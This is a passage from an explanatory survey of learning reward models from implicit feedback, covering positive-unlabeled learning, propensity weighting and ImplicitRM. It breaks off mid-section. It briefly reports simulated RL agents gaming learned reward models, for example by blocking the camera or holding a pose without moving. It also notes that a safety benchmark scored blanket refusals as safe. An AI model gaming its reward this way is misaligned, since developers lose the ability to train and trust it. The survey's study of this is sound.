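They also point out that researchers often tune PU methods on a validation set that includes true negatives, which a developer with only thumbs-up data does not have. On the same photographs, one method reached 81.8% accuracy when the team chose its settings using true labels, but only 50.2%, about the same as guessing, when they used just positives and unlabeled data. The non-negative estimator is a safer choice because it lost less than one percentage point in the same comparison, once the positives were back in the pool.

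### Imitation when the agent is improving

PU learning was first used in reinforcement learning for robots that learn from demonstrations. The expert's demonstrations correspond to the thumbs-up answers. Nobody has said whether the robot's own attempts are any good, so they correspond to the answers that got no feedback.

A popular way to learn from demonstrations is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains two models in alternation. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell situations in the expert's demonstrations from situations the agent gets into. Let D(x) be the probability it gives that situation x came from the expert. The agent then receives the reward

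r(x) = −log(1 − D(x)),

so it earns more by getting into situations that look like the expert's. As the agent changes, the discriminator trains again on its latest behaviour. In theory the process ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) argue that this setup goes wrong as the agent gets better. The discriminator treats all of the agent's behaviour as negative, which is reasonable at the start, when the agent moves at random and fails. Later the agent succeeds more often, but the discriminator still has to separate its successes from the expert's. The only differences left may be irrelevant, such as the lighting in a camera image. A discriminator that relies on those will give low rewards whatever the agent does.

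Their solution is to train the discriminator to separate success from failure, treating the demonstrations as known successes and the agent's experience as an unlabeled mix of both. They use the non-negative PU risk, with demonstrations to estimate E[ℓ₁ | y = 1] and E[ℓ₀ | y = 1] and the agent's stored experience to estimate E[ℓ₀]. When the agent succeeds, the discriminator is then no longer trained to treat that success as a failure.

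The paper also uses PU learning to judge where a reward model is reliable. A reward model trained on a limited set of situations with known rewards will mistakenly give high scores to some of the unfamiliar situations that the agent reaches during reinforcement learning. Xu and Denil therefore train a second classifier, using the situations with known rewards as positives and the agent's experience again as the unlabeled pool. The agent receives the predicted reward if the classifier's output is above 0.5, and zero otherwise. "Positive" here means that the reward model is trustworthy, so the classifier does not model approval.

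They tested both uses on three simulated tasks: making a two-legged figure walk, lifting a banana-shaped object with a robot arm, and stacking a red cube on a blue one with a robot arm. The reward models saw only camera images. Walking and lifting had 50 demonstrations each and stacking had 200, all from an agent trained on the true reward. For the experiments with known rewards, the team used the same numbers of recordings, taken at different stages of an expert agent's training. Each result is the average of five trials.

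In the imitation experiments, every method came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the start and the agent didn't learn the task. A stronger version of GAIL, which randomly altered the images to make memorising harder, did better. The non-negative PU version learned faster still and came close to the expert. At stacking, the PU version fell short of the best possible performance but beat the stronger GAIL by a wide margin.

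Xu and Denil also tested the explanation directly by running the lifting discriminators on expert demonstrations held back from training. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator still classified the demonstrations it had trained on as expert, but did so for fewer and fewer of the held-back ones. The PU discriminator classified all the demonstrations in both sets as expert. It also classified a growing share of the agent's behaviour as success, and this share ended near the assumed η of 0.5. The share is weak evidence about the agent's real success rate, since the PU risk pushes it towards whatever η the developer has chosen.

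The experiments with known rewards had similar results. At lifting, only the agent trained with the non-negative PU classifier did as well as one trained on the true reward. At stacking, a classifier that treated all the agent's experience as negative worked as well as PU early on, but its agent then stopped improving and got worse. The agent trained with PU reached the best possible performance. Without any such classifier, agents exploited the reward model. The walking figure held a walking pose without moving. The lifting agent dropped the object and still collected reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view, and the stacking agent blocked the camera's view of all the objects. The PU classifier reduced the reward in these cases.

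In a final test, the team changed the shapes of the other objects on the table between the demonstrations and the agent's training. This gave the discriminator an easy but irrelevant way to tell the demonstrations from the agent's experience. The PU methods still beat their counterparts that treated the agent's experience as negative.

On the lifting task, low values of η led the discriminator to classify almost everything as a failure, and high values led it to classify almost everything as a success. At η = 0.5, it classified both held-out demonstrations and known failures correctly, and the agent performed best. Xu and Denil note that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations. They kept η fixed during training, even though the true share of successes rises as the agent improves.

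They found the value of 0.5 by trying several values and comparing the results. Researchers can do this with a simulator because it measures success. A developer who has only a log of thumbs-up and silence would need another way to tell that a reward model had started scoring everything as good.

Xu and Denil also suggest an extension that would suit products with a thumbs-down button. The algebra that gives the loss on disliked answers from liked and unlabeled ones also works with liked and disliked swapped, so a developer with both kinds of reaction could combine the two estimates. This would also require the thumbs-down answers to be a random sample of all disliked answers, which seems no more likely than SCAR.

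### Recorded data with a fixed η

Żołna and colleagues applied the idea to recorded data. Their method, ORIL, first uses the PU risk to train a reward model to separate demonstrations from unlabeled recordings. It then scores all the recordings with that model and trains the agent on them. To limit memorising, the team trains the reward model on only half of the unlabeled data and randomly alters the model's input images.

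Their experiments help separate the effect of PU learning from the effect of having any reward model. The table gives the average return over three runs for two of the robot-arm tasks. "Early-frame constraint" is a rival method that penalises a reward model for distinguishing demonstrations from other recordings by their first few frames, before the robot has done anything meaningful.

| Reward used for training | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
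|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, no PU correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with PU correction | 214 | 257 |
| Learned, with early-frame constraint | 224 | 178 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

On the sliding task, learning a reward model brought most of the improvement, and the PU correction added about a third as much. On the stacking task, the two steps helped about equally. The PU correction was more consistent across tasks than the early-frame constraint, which did slightly better at sliding but much worse at stacking. Each method had only three runs, so the smaller differences are less certain.

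ORIL also performed well with bad data. For four simulated movement tasks, the team doubled the set of recordings by adding only poor behaviour. On a walking task, ORIL's score went from 829 to 836, while the score of an agent that copied all the recordings fell from 396 to 248. ORIL's score fell on two tasks, by 13% and 27%, but it still did better than copying.

Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 in every experiment, but they report that only about a quarter of the robot-arm episodes succeeded, so the assumed share was roughly twice the true one. The method still worked, even though the loss they give does not include the floor at zero. One likely reason is that the agent only needs the recorded actions ranked from better to worse, and a reward model that scores everything too high can still rank them roughly correctly. The random image changes and the split data probably also reduced the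 memorising that the floor is meant to prevent. ORIL's results are encouraging for developers who need only a ranking, but they do not show that its estimates of success were accurate.

### A larger comparison of imitation methods

The strongest check on Xu and Denil's result is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), in which a Google team trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying dozens of design choices. One of these was how to stop the discriminator from overfitting. The options included the PU loss, several techniques designed for adversarial training, and two standard machine learning techniques: dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps its parameters small.

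The large gain from PU learning did not carry over to most of these tasks. On the four easiest, agents did very well with no protection against overfitting, and none of the techniques added much. Spectral normalization, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, was best overall, closely followed by dropout and weight decay. The PU loss was also more sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate. It worked best with a rate more than a hundred times lower than the agent's, so a researcher using ordinary settings could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

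The PU loss did beat spectral normalization on two tasks, in which a simulated hand opened a door or hammered a nail. The demonstrations for these tasks came from people instead of trained agents. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators overfit more easily to human demonstrations, which contain quirks such as pauses to think. This fits Xu and Denil's explanation, because such quirks let a discriminator recognise the expert without learning anything about the task. User feedback also comes from people, so the result may carry over, but two tasks are limited evidence.

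The comparison also complicates two earlier findings. A value of η = 0.7 worked well on most tasks, whereas Xu and Denil had found 0.5 best for lifting. The floor at zero helped on the standard movement tasks, but the version without it did much better on the tasks with the simulated hand.

Orsini and colleagues did not repeat Xu and Denil's experiments, which used camera images. They gave their discriminators measurements such as joint positions, which offer far fewer irrelevant details to memorise, so the original gain may well be real for images. But their larger study casts doubt on the idea that relabeling the agent's experience is the only good solution, or usually the best one. Much of the benefit seems to come from preventing the discriminator from memorising, which simpler techniques that need no value of η can also do.

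### Positive-unlabeled learning for language models

*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the PU idea to language models that an organisation runs on its own computers. The organisation may be able to get example answers from a stronger model but unable to pay for human ratings or thousands of judgements from that model.

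For each prompt, the stronger model (the teacher) writes one answer, which the method treats as a known positive. The small model (the student) writes several answers, which form the unlabeled pool. Some of these may be as good as the teacher's, so treating them all as inferior would create false negatives. The student then scores each of its answers with the teacher's answer in view, and subtracts the score it gives the teacher's answer. The method turns these differences into weights that add up to one, with higher weights for better answers. The method then trains the student to make its highly weighted answers more likely, with a KL penalty to keep the student close to where it started.

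The team tested this on two writing tasks, two kinds of mathematics problem and two tasks about images. A separate, larger model compared the students' answers with those of GPT-4o. On geometry problems, a student built on Qwen2.5-7B won 61.3% of comparisons before this training and 72.4% after. One alternative paired an answer from the teacher with one from the student and always marked the student's as worse, which is close to counting unlabeled answers as negative. It lowered the win rate on geometry to 45.7%. On the first writing task, the same student started at 53.8%, fell to 49.2% with the alternative, and rose to 58.8% with the full method.

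These results support the basic argument against treating every unlabeled answer as bad. They are much weaker evidence for the PU risk, because the method does not use it. Training does not involve η or subtract anything to correct the loss on the pool. Kou and colleagues prove that the weights follow the same order as the student's own scores, so the method can only be as good as the student's judgement of its own answers. The full method also differs from the forced pairs in other ways, including how many answers it samples for each prompt.

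The unlabeled answers in this study also differ from user silence because nobody had a chance to react to them. The study therefore doesn't face the problem that people react more readily to some answers than to others. Researchers who work on that problem with language-model data use the PU risk as a baseline and try to improve on it by modelling who reacts.

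## Modelling who gives feedback and when

PU learning gave wrong results for the factual answers and chatty replies because it treated the 170 copied answers as typical of everything people liked. A developer can correct for this if they know the propensity for each kind of answer, which is the probability that someone copies an answer they like. With propensities of 0.6 for factual answers and 0.05 for chatty replies, each copied factual answer represents 1/0.6, or about 1.67, liked ones, and each copied chatty reply represents 20.

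| | Copied | Propensity | Weight | Estimated number liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 150 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 250 |
| Chatty replies | 20 | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

Both estimates match the true numbers. Statisticians call this method inverse propensity weighting. It is based on the idea that a developer has to work out why people stay silent before learning from their silence, because some outputs are more likely to get reactions than others, regardless of quality.

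### Weighting when dislikes are visible

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied the method to film ratings. People mostly watch and rate films they like. To imitate this, the researchers took a dataset in which they knew every rating and revealed about 5% of the ratings, favouring high ones. They then compared two sets of predictions, one with some 1-star ratings wrongly predicted as 5 stars and the other with the same number of 4-star ratings wrongly predicted as 5 stars.

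The second set is better, with an average error of 0.026 stars against 0.102 for the first. But averaging over only the visible ratings gave 0.173 for the second set and 0.011 for the first. This made the first set look better because its serious mistakes were on films that people rarely rate. When the team divided each visible error by the chance that its rating was visible, they recovered the correct averages for both sets.

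This weighting works because a low rating has some chance of appearing. It doesn't work for copies and hearts, because users never copy or heart an answer they dislike, so there are no disliked answers among them to weight.

### Weighting when only approval is visible

Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, and *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* get around this in the same way, by working out the disliked cases through subtraction. With ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ again standing for the loss if the person approved and if she did not, the loss for one answer is

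(s / e(x)) · ℓ₁(x) + (1 − s / e(x)) · ℓ₀(x).

A silent reply counts once as disliked. A copied chatty reply counts 20 times as liked and −19 times as disliked. The negative weight is needed because each copied reply stands for 20 liked ones, and the other 19 are among the silent replies, where the formula counts them as disliked. The example has 480 silent chatty replies and 20 copied ones, so the total weight on "disliked" is 480 − 20 × 19 = 100, which is the true number of disliked chatty replies.

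The formula gives the right loss on average because s averages P(y = 1 | x) · e(x), and dividing by e(x) leaves the chance of approval. If every answer has the same propensity c, the formula reduces to the PU risk.

The large weights make the result unstable. The number of copied chatty replies will often be four higher or lower by chance, and each copy changes the estimate by 20, so a developer could easily get 320 or 480 instead of 400. The variance formula that Saito and colleagues derive implies that one chatty reply adds about 26 times as much noise as one factual answer, if the two losses differ by the same amount in both cases.

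Their remedy is to set a minimum propensity. With a minimum of 0.1, each copied chatty reply would count only 10 times, which halves the noise but also halves the estimate to 200. A minimum of 1 would be equivalent to the naive method. In a test on film data with known propensities, weighting beat the naive method at every level of bias they tried, but only slightly where the bias was most severe, because the weights were largest there.

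Mistakes in estimating a propensity also matter more when the propensity is small. A developer who assumed 4% instead of 5% for the chatty replies would conclude that people liked all 500, and one who assumed 6% would conclude that they liked 333.

### Where the propensities come from

Estimating these propensities is the weakest part of the recommender work. In their main test, which used song ratings from Yahoo, Saito and colleagues estimated each song's propensity from its popularity. They divided the song's number of positive reactions by that of the most popular song and took the square root, so a song with a quarter as many positive reactions as the most popular one gets a propensity of 0.5.

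This correction cannot change the average order of the songs. A reaction rate divided by its square root is the square root of the rate, so the song with more reactions still ranks higher. The correction can only narrow the gaps between songs, which probably leaves more room for each listener's taste. Applied to the assistant, it would still rank the factual answers above the chatty replies.

The weighted method did help on the Yahoo data. The test used ratings that listeners gave to randomly chosen songs, so it measured approval rather than just later clicks. On a standard score for the top five recommendations, the weighted method scored 20.4% higher than a rival that estimates which items each user saw and gives those more weight. For the less popular half of the songs, it beat the best rival by 11.8%, though that rival did better when only the first recommendation counted. Saito and colleagues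 suspect this weaker result came from their propensities, which were the same for every listener even though some listeners react far more than others.

Saito extended the approach in 2020 to models that compare pairs of items. Ren, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, describe the method and its main weakness. The weight on a pair, with item i as the preferred one, is

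(sᵢ / eᵢ) · (1 − sⱼ / eⱼ).

If i and j are both copied chatty replies, the weight is 20 × −19 = −380. Saito cut off large negative weights, which brings back some bias. Ren and colleagues use only pairs in which i got a reaction and j did not, and weight each pair by 1/eᵢ times the probability that the user disliked j, given her silence. If i is a copied chatty reply, the weight is about 14 when j is a factual answer and about 4 when j is a chatty reply, because people liked most of the chatty replies they didn't react to. Computing these probabilities requires a first estimate of approval, which Ren and colleagues took from Saito's earlier model.

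On the Yahoo songs, the top-five score was 0.104 for ordinary pairwise training, 0.107 for Saito's version and 0.110 for the new one. Without the cut-off, Saito's version scored 0.104, the same as ordinary training.

Ren and colleagues also ran a seven-day live test at Tencent. The new model replaced an ordinary pairwise model that supplied about 30% of the items in a content app. Time spent in the app rose by 0.7% per person, and the most popular items appeared 2.4% less often. This is useful evidence that the weighting has an effect in a real product, although time spent in an app doesn't directly measure approval.

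### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting relies entirely on the propensities. Doubly robust estimation adds a second model that predicts the loss on every case, and uses the weights only to correct its mistakes. Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, give the standard form for ratings. Let o be 1 if someone rated the case and 0 if nobody did, a the chance of a rating, ℓ the actual loss and ℓ̂ the predicted loss. The estimate for each case is

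ℓ̂ + (o / a) · (ℓ − ℓ̂).

Suppose there are 100 answers with a true average loss of 0.4, and each has a 10% chance of getting a rating. Ten people give ratings, and the average loss on those ten answers is also 0.4.

| Assumed chance of a rating | Predicted loss | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (right) | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 (wrong) | 0.4 (right) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
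| 0.2 (wrong) | 0.5 (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.45 |

The estimate is correct if either the propensities or the predicted losses are correct. Very small propensities can still make it very inaccurate, because the correction divides by them. Li and colleagues' version, SDR, divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that no weight can exceed 1. To ensure that the estimate still needs only one of the two to be correct, SDR also adjusts the propensities until the weighted average of the predicted losses on rated cases equals their plain average over all cases.

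The formula is harder to apply to silence because it needs o. A star rating shows that the person judged the film, but a click log does not record which unclicked items she looked at. For search results, Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, replaces o with the average chance that people look at a result in that position on the page.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning in Implicit Feedback from Data Missing-Not-At-Random Perspective* (2025) instead guesses o for each item. It draws a boundary around the clicked items using a one-class method, which learns the region that examples of one class cover. It treats silent items inside the boundary as seen and rejected, and those outside it as never seen. The silent items most similar to the clicked ones therefore become the dislikes. That may be tolerable in a shop where nearly everyone clicks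 on what they see and like, but it would be a serious mistake for a chat assistant, because many of the silent answers that resemble copied ones are good even though nobody copied them.

The same work proves that these estimates are biased when a hidden factor affects both approval and reacting. For example, people in a hurry may prefer short answers and be less likely to press a button. To guard against this, it proposes assuming that the true propensity lies within a range and training against the worst case. If the estimated propensity is 0.05 and the hidden factor can double or halve the odds of a reaction, the weight could be anywhere from 10.5 to 39.

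### Four hidden groups

Wang and colleagues apply these ideas to reward models for language models. Their method, ImplicitRM, divides answers into four groups according to y (whether the person approves) and t (whether she would react if she did): positive-active, negative-active, positive-passive and negative-passive. A copied answer is always positive-active, but a silent one could belong to any of the other three.

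For each answer, one model estimates the probability ŷ that the person approves, and another estimates the propensity ê. Together, these estimates give the probability of each group. For example, suppose a chatty reply with ŷ = 0.8 and ê = 0.05 gets no reaction. The probability of silence was 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.96, and the probability that the person would like the reply but not react was 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Given the silence, the probability that the person liked the reply is therefore 0.76 / 0.96, or about 79%. The table gives all three weights for this reply and, for comparison, for a factual answer that also got no reaction.

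| Group | Weight if silent | Chatty reply (ŷ = 0.8, ê = 0.05) | Factual answer (ŷ = 0.5, ê = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-passive | ŷ(1 − ê) / (1 − ŷê) | 0.792 | 0.286 |
| Negative-active | (1 − ŷ)ê / (1 − ŷê) | 0.010 | 0.429 |
| Negative-passive | (1 − ŷ)(1 − ê) / (1 − ŷê) | 0.198 | 0.286 |

These weights serve as soft labels for training both models. Let w be the total weight of the two positive groups and v the total weight of the two active groups. For a copied answer, both are 1. The two losses are

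−[w log ŷ + (1 − w) log(1 − ŷ)] for the preference model, and

−[v log ê + (1 − v) log(1 − ê)] for the propensity model.

For the silent chatty reply, w is 0.792 and the model predicts 0.8, so the silence barely changes its prediction. For the silent factual answer, w is 0.286 and the model predicts 0.5, so training lowers the prediction much more. The naive method would use a target of 0 in both cases.

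For each batch of answers, the training algorithm computes ŷ, ê and the group weights, then updates both models while holding the weights fixed. Once training ends, the preference model serves as the reward model, and the developer no longer needs the propensity model.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the group probabilities are correct, the preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from the true preferences. This condition is hard to meet because computing the right group probabilities for an answer that received no feedback requires knowing how likely people are to approve of it, which is what the model is supposed to learn.

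*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* uses the same weights for silent cases, but warns that when the weights come from the model's own predictions, the loss is a biased estimate of the true loss. A model that predicts approval for every answer would get a loss of zero, because every silent answer would count as positive-passive. The paper recommends using this kind of training mainly to estimate the propensities, and then retraining the classifier with the weighted loss if liked and disliked cases overlap.

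Recorded reactions reveal only the product ŷ × ê, just as a count of thumbs-up reveals only the product of η and c.

### Tests with simulated silence

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets of rated answers. HelpSteer has helpfulness scores, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has ratings of how harmful each answer is. They turned each score into a yes/no preference by splitting at the median, then hid some approvals to imitate silence. For every method, they trained a small network on top of the same frozen language model, by default an existing reward model built on Llama 3.

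The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions of the hidden preference and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as disapproval | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| SDR | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Saito's pairwise method | 0.104 | 0.414 | 0.628 |
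| Non-negative PU | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM has the highest R² on all three datasets. It leads the best of the fifteen other methods by between 0.03 and 0.05, much less than it leads the naive method. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, some other methods have a lower average absolute error. Non-negative PU beats SDR on two datasets and loses to it on PKU-SafeRLHF. The weighting and SDR results are not a fair test of propensity methods in general, because the team ran versions designed for visible dislikes and treated silent answers as dislikes.

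The advantage over the naive method also held with other language models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, R² rose from 0.479 to 0.755 with Qwen3-8B and from 0.613 to 0.806 with Qwen3-32B.

Wang and colleagues attribute ImplicitRM's lead over PU methods to PU learning's assumption of equal propensities. But their simulation gave every liked answer the same propensity. A simulated user reacted to a liked answer with probability 1 and to a disliked one with probability 0.5. The 0.5 doesn't affect the log, since a disliked answer never produces a positive reaction. The team then hid approvals at random to reach their chosen label frequency c. This is exactly SCAR, and it doesn't model the difference between factual answers and chatty replies. ImplicitRM's lead must have some other cause, such as how the methods cope with limited data or how the team set η.

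R² also makes the naive method look worse than it may be. Suppose people like half the answers, c is 0.1, and a naive model separates liked from disliked answers perfectly, predicting 0.1 for the liked ones and 0 for the rest. The ranking has no errors, but R² is −0.62 because the predictions for liked answers are far too low. With c = 0.9, the same model would get 0.98. In the experiments, the gap between ImplicitRM and the naive method on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as c rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Wang and colleagues attribute this to fewer false negatives. There are fewer as c rises, but much of the gap could come from predictions that are too low rather than from ranking errors. A developer who only needs to rank answers would lose less by using the naive method than these figures suggest.

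The team also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. One version left out the positive-passive group, so no silent answer could count as liked. The other froze the propensity model.

| Version | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No positive-passive group | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| Frozen propensity model | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| Full method | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

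Both changes worsen the results, but the reasons are unclear. Without the positive-passive group, every silent answer has w = 0, which makes the preference loss identical to the naive one. The result on HelpSteer should then be close to the naive method's 0.118, but the reported result is 0.244. Wang and colleagues' labels do not explain the discrepancy, because their table marks this version as the one that still handles false negatives, while their text describes it as the one that does not. They interpret the worse result from freezing the propensity model as a sign that propensities differ between answers. In data where all liked answers have the same propensity, it more likely means that the frozen estimate was wrong.

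*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* reports a better test of unequal propensities, though not on language models. The test used eight standard classification datasets, with propensities that varied between 0.2 and 0.8 according to a few added attributes. Estimating approval and propensity together ranked cases significantly better across the datasets than the naive method or two methods that assume SCAR. The naive method sometimes beat the SCAR methods, which were designed to label the right share of cases as positive but labelled the wrong ones. The experimenters specified which attributes affected the propensity. A developer using this method would have to know, for example, that copying depends on the type of question and not on how good the answer is.

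Simulated reactions also always match the user's opinion of the answer. ImplicitRM gives every copied answer a target of 1, so it would count an accidental or careless copy as full approval. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future work. It could matter a great deal for a dataset like PKU-SafeRLHF, where the simulation assumes that people approve of the less harmful answers, because real users who ask for something harmful may well copy the answer that provides it.

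### From the reward model to a safer policy

Wang and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two policies with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. Training ran for 20 steps with four answers per prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether the policies' responses to harmful requests were safe. The table gives the share of safe responses on three safety benchmarks.

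| Policy and reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, silence as disapproval | 0.838 | 0.901 | 0.765 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SDR | 0.885 | 0.914 | 0.818 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ImplicitRM | 0.926 | 0.971 | 0.883 |
| Qwen3-4B, silence as disapproval | 0.908 | 0.922 | 0.809 |
| Qwen3-4B, SDR | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-4B, ImplicitRM | 0.982 | 0.987 | 0.897 |

On HarmBench, switching from the naive reward model to ImplicitRM cut Qwen2.5-7B's share of unsafe responses from 16.2% to 7.4%. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than R², because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so rewards that are uniformly too low should make little difference. The ImplicitRM reward model probably ranked answers better than the naive one. The comparison did not include non-negative PU. The best rival was usually two to four percentage points behind ImplicitRM,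 and was either a method for noisy labels or another PU method, depending on the benchmark.

The scores measure only safety. The judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as safe, so a policy that refused every request, even harmless ones, would have got a perfect score.

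## Reading silence as part of how a person teaches

A dog trainer can teach a dog to sit without scolding it, by giving it a treat when it sits and nothing when it wanders off. After a while, a missing treat works as a mild punishment. Another trainer might speak up only when the dog misbehaves, so her dog can take silence as a good sign. Both trainers stay silent on purpose, unlike the spreadsheet user who closed her chat window.

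In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue that silence from a deliberate teacher has no fixed meaning, so a learner must know or infer the teacher's habits before it can use the silence. They built two learning algorithms around this idea.

### Three numbers for each teacher

In their model, an agent sees a situation, takes one action, and receives a reward, a punishment or no response. Each situation has one correct action. The teacher judges whether the agent took it, and is wrong with probability ε. After an action she thinks correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. After an action she thinks wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment.

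Write y = 1 for a correct action and y = 0 for a wrong one. The probabilities of silence are then

P(silence | y = 1) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | y = 0) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−.

The trainer with the treats has a low μ+ and a high μ−, which Loftin and colleagues call a reward-focused strategy. A punishment-focused teacher has a high μ+ and a low μ−, and a balanced teacher reacts to most correct and incorrect actions. The table uses an error rate of ε = 0.05. Its last two columns give the chance that an action was correct if the teacher stayed silent, first for an agent that gets half its actions right and then for one that gets 90% right.

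| Teacher | μ+ | μ− | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Silent action correct (half right) | Silent action correct (90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 90% |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 14% | 59% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 86% | 98% |

Correct actions met with silence make up 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126 of all actions, and wrong actions met with silence make up 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.086. Dividing 0.126 by the sum of the two gives the 59%. Silence from a reward-focused teacher always lowers the chance that an action was correct. But if the agent gets more than 86% of its actions right, an action met with silence is still more likely to be correct than wrong.

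The formula for the thousand answers is a special case of this one, with ε = 0, μ+ = 1 − c, and μ− = 1 because users cannot express disapproval with a heart button. The trainer with the treats rewards nine good actions in ten, so her silence is much more informative than a typical chatbot user's.

### Learning from a teacher with known habits

The simpler of the two algorithms, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), needs the values of ε, μ+ and μ− in advance. For each situation, it tracks the probability that each action is the correct one. The agent takes the most probable action and observes the response. SABL then multiplies each action's probability by the chance of that response if that action were correct, and rescales the results to add up to one.

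Suppose an agent can run left, right, up or down, and a reward-focused teacher wants it to run right. Each direction starts with a 25% probability of being correct. The agent runs left and the teacher stays silent, which has a probability of 0.14 if left is correct and 0.86 if it is not. Left therefore falls to 5%, and each of the others rises to 32%. The agent then runs up and again gets no response, which leaves left and up at 7% each and right and down at 43% each. When it runs right and gets a reward, right rises to 93%.

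If the developer had set SABL to treat this teacher as balanced, neither silence would have changed its estimates, and the agent might have run left several more times. Treating her as punishment-focused would have been much worse. The estimated probability that left was correct would have risen to 67% after one silence and 93% after two, so the agent would have kept running the wrong way while she waited for something to reward.

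### Working out the teacher's habits

The second algorithm, I-SABL (the I stands for "inferring"), estimates the teacher's strategy during training. It can do this because explicit feedback soon reveals the correct action in some situations. For example, a teacher may reward the agent several times for running right in one situation. If she is usually silent when it runs another way there, she is probably reward-focused, and her silence in other situations probably means "wrong" too.

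I-SABL starts with a random guess at the correct action in every situation, and treats all values of μ+ and μ− between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It then alternates between two steps. It first weights each combination of μ+ and μ− by how well it explains the whole training history, given the current guesses. It then uses those weights to choose a new action for each situation, picking the one with the highest value of

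rewards − punishments + v × silences.

These are the numbers of each response that the action has received in that situation. The two steps repeat until the guesses stop changing. The number v is the value of one silence measured in rewards:

v = average of ln[P(silence | y = 1) / P(silence | y = 0)], divided by ln[(1 − ε) / ε].

The average runs over the weighted combinations of μ+ and μ−. If the algorithm assigned probability 1 to the reward-focused teacher from the table, v would be −1.82 / 2.94, or about −0.62. A silence would then count against an action about 60% as much as a punishment would. For the punishment-focused teacher, v would be +0.62, and for the balanced one it would be zero.

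Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a more general version, in which a robot keeps a joint probability over what a person wants and how she teaches. In one simulation, a person shows a robot which screws count as short. She may point to a short screw at random, or to one near the cut-off length, from which the robot can learn much more. Robots that inferred her method along with the cut-off made fewer sorting errors than robots that assumed everyone used the same method. Even when they started with wrong beliefs about which method was more common, they eventually made fewer errors. The simulated people never changed their method, though real teachers sometimes do.

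### How people taught a virtual dog

Loftin and colleagues tested their algorithms on a game. A dog stands in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat appears at one of 12 points around the edges. The dog runs to one of the four edges and chases the rat away if it has picked the right edge. People could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they ended the session when they thought the dog was trained.

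The team classified each training session by whether the person reacted to more than half of the correct actions and to more than half of the wrong ones. A teacher who did neither counted as inactive. The volunteers came from a university and two online dog-training communities. The paid workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and some of them trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog. The row for paid workers includes only sessions in which the agent got at least half the situations right.

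| Sessions | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 93 | 125 | 6 | 3 |
| Paid workers | 446 | 59 | 4 | 10 |

Reward-focused sessions made up 55% of the total among volunteers but only 11% among paid workers. Recruitment probably explains much of this difference. In the first of two volunteer studies, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers also earned a bonus if the agent reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to react to everything. The agent's appearance made no significant difference.

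These categories hide some useful differences between teachers. A teacher who stays silent after 5% of correct actions and 45% of wrong ones counts as balanced, yet she is nine times as likely to be silent after a wrong action, and I-SABL could still learn from that. Only 10 of the 746 sessions were punishment-focused, so very few of these people used silence as their main way of showing approval.

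### Whether reading silence helped

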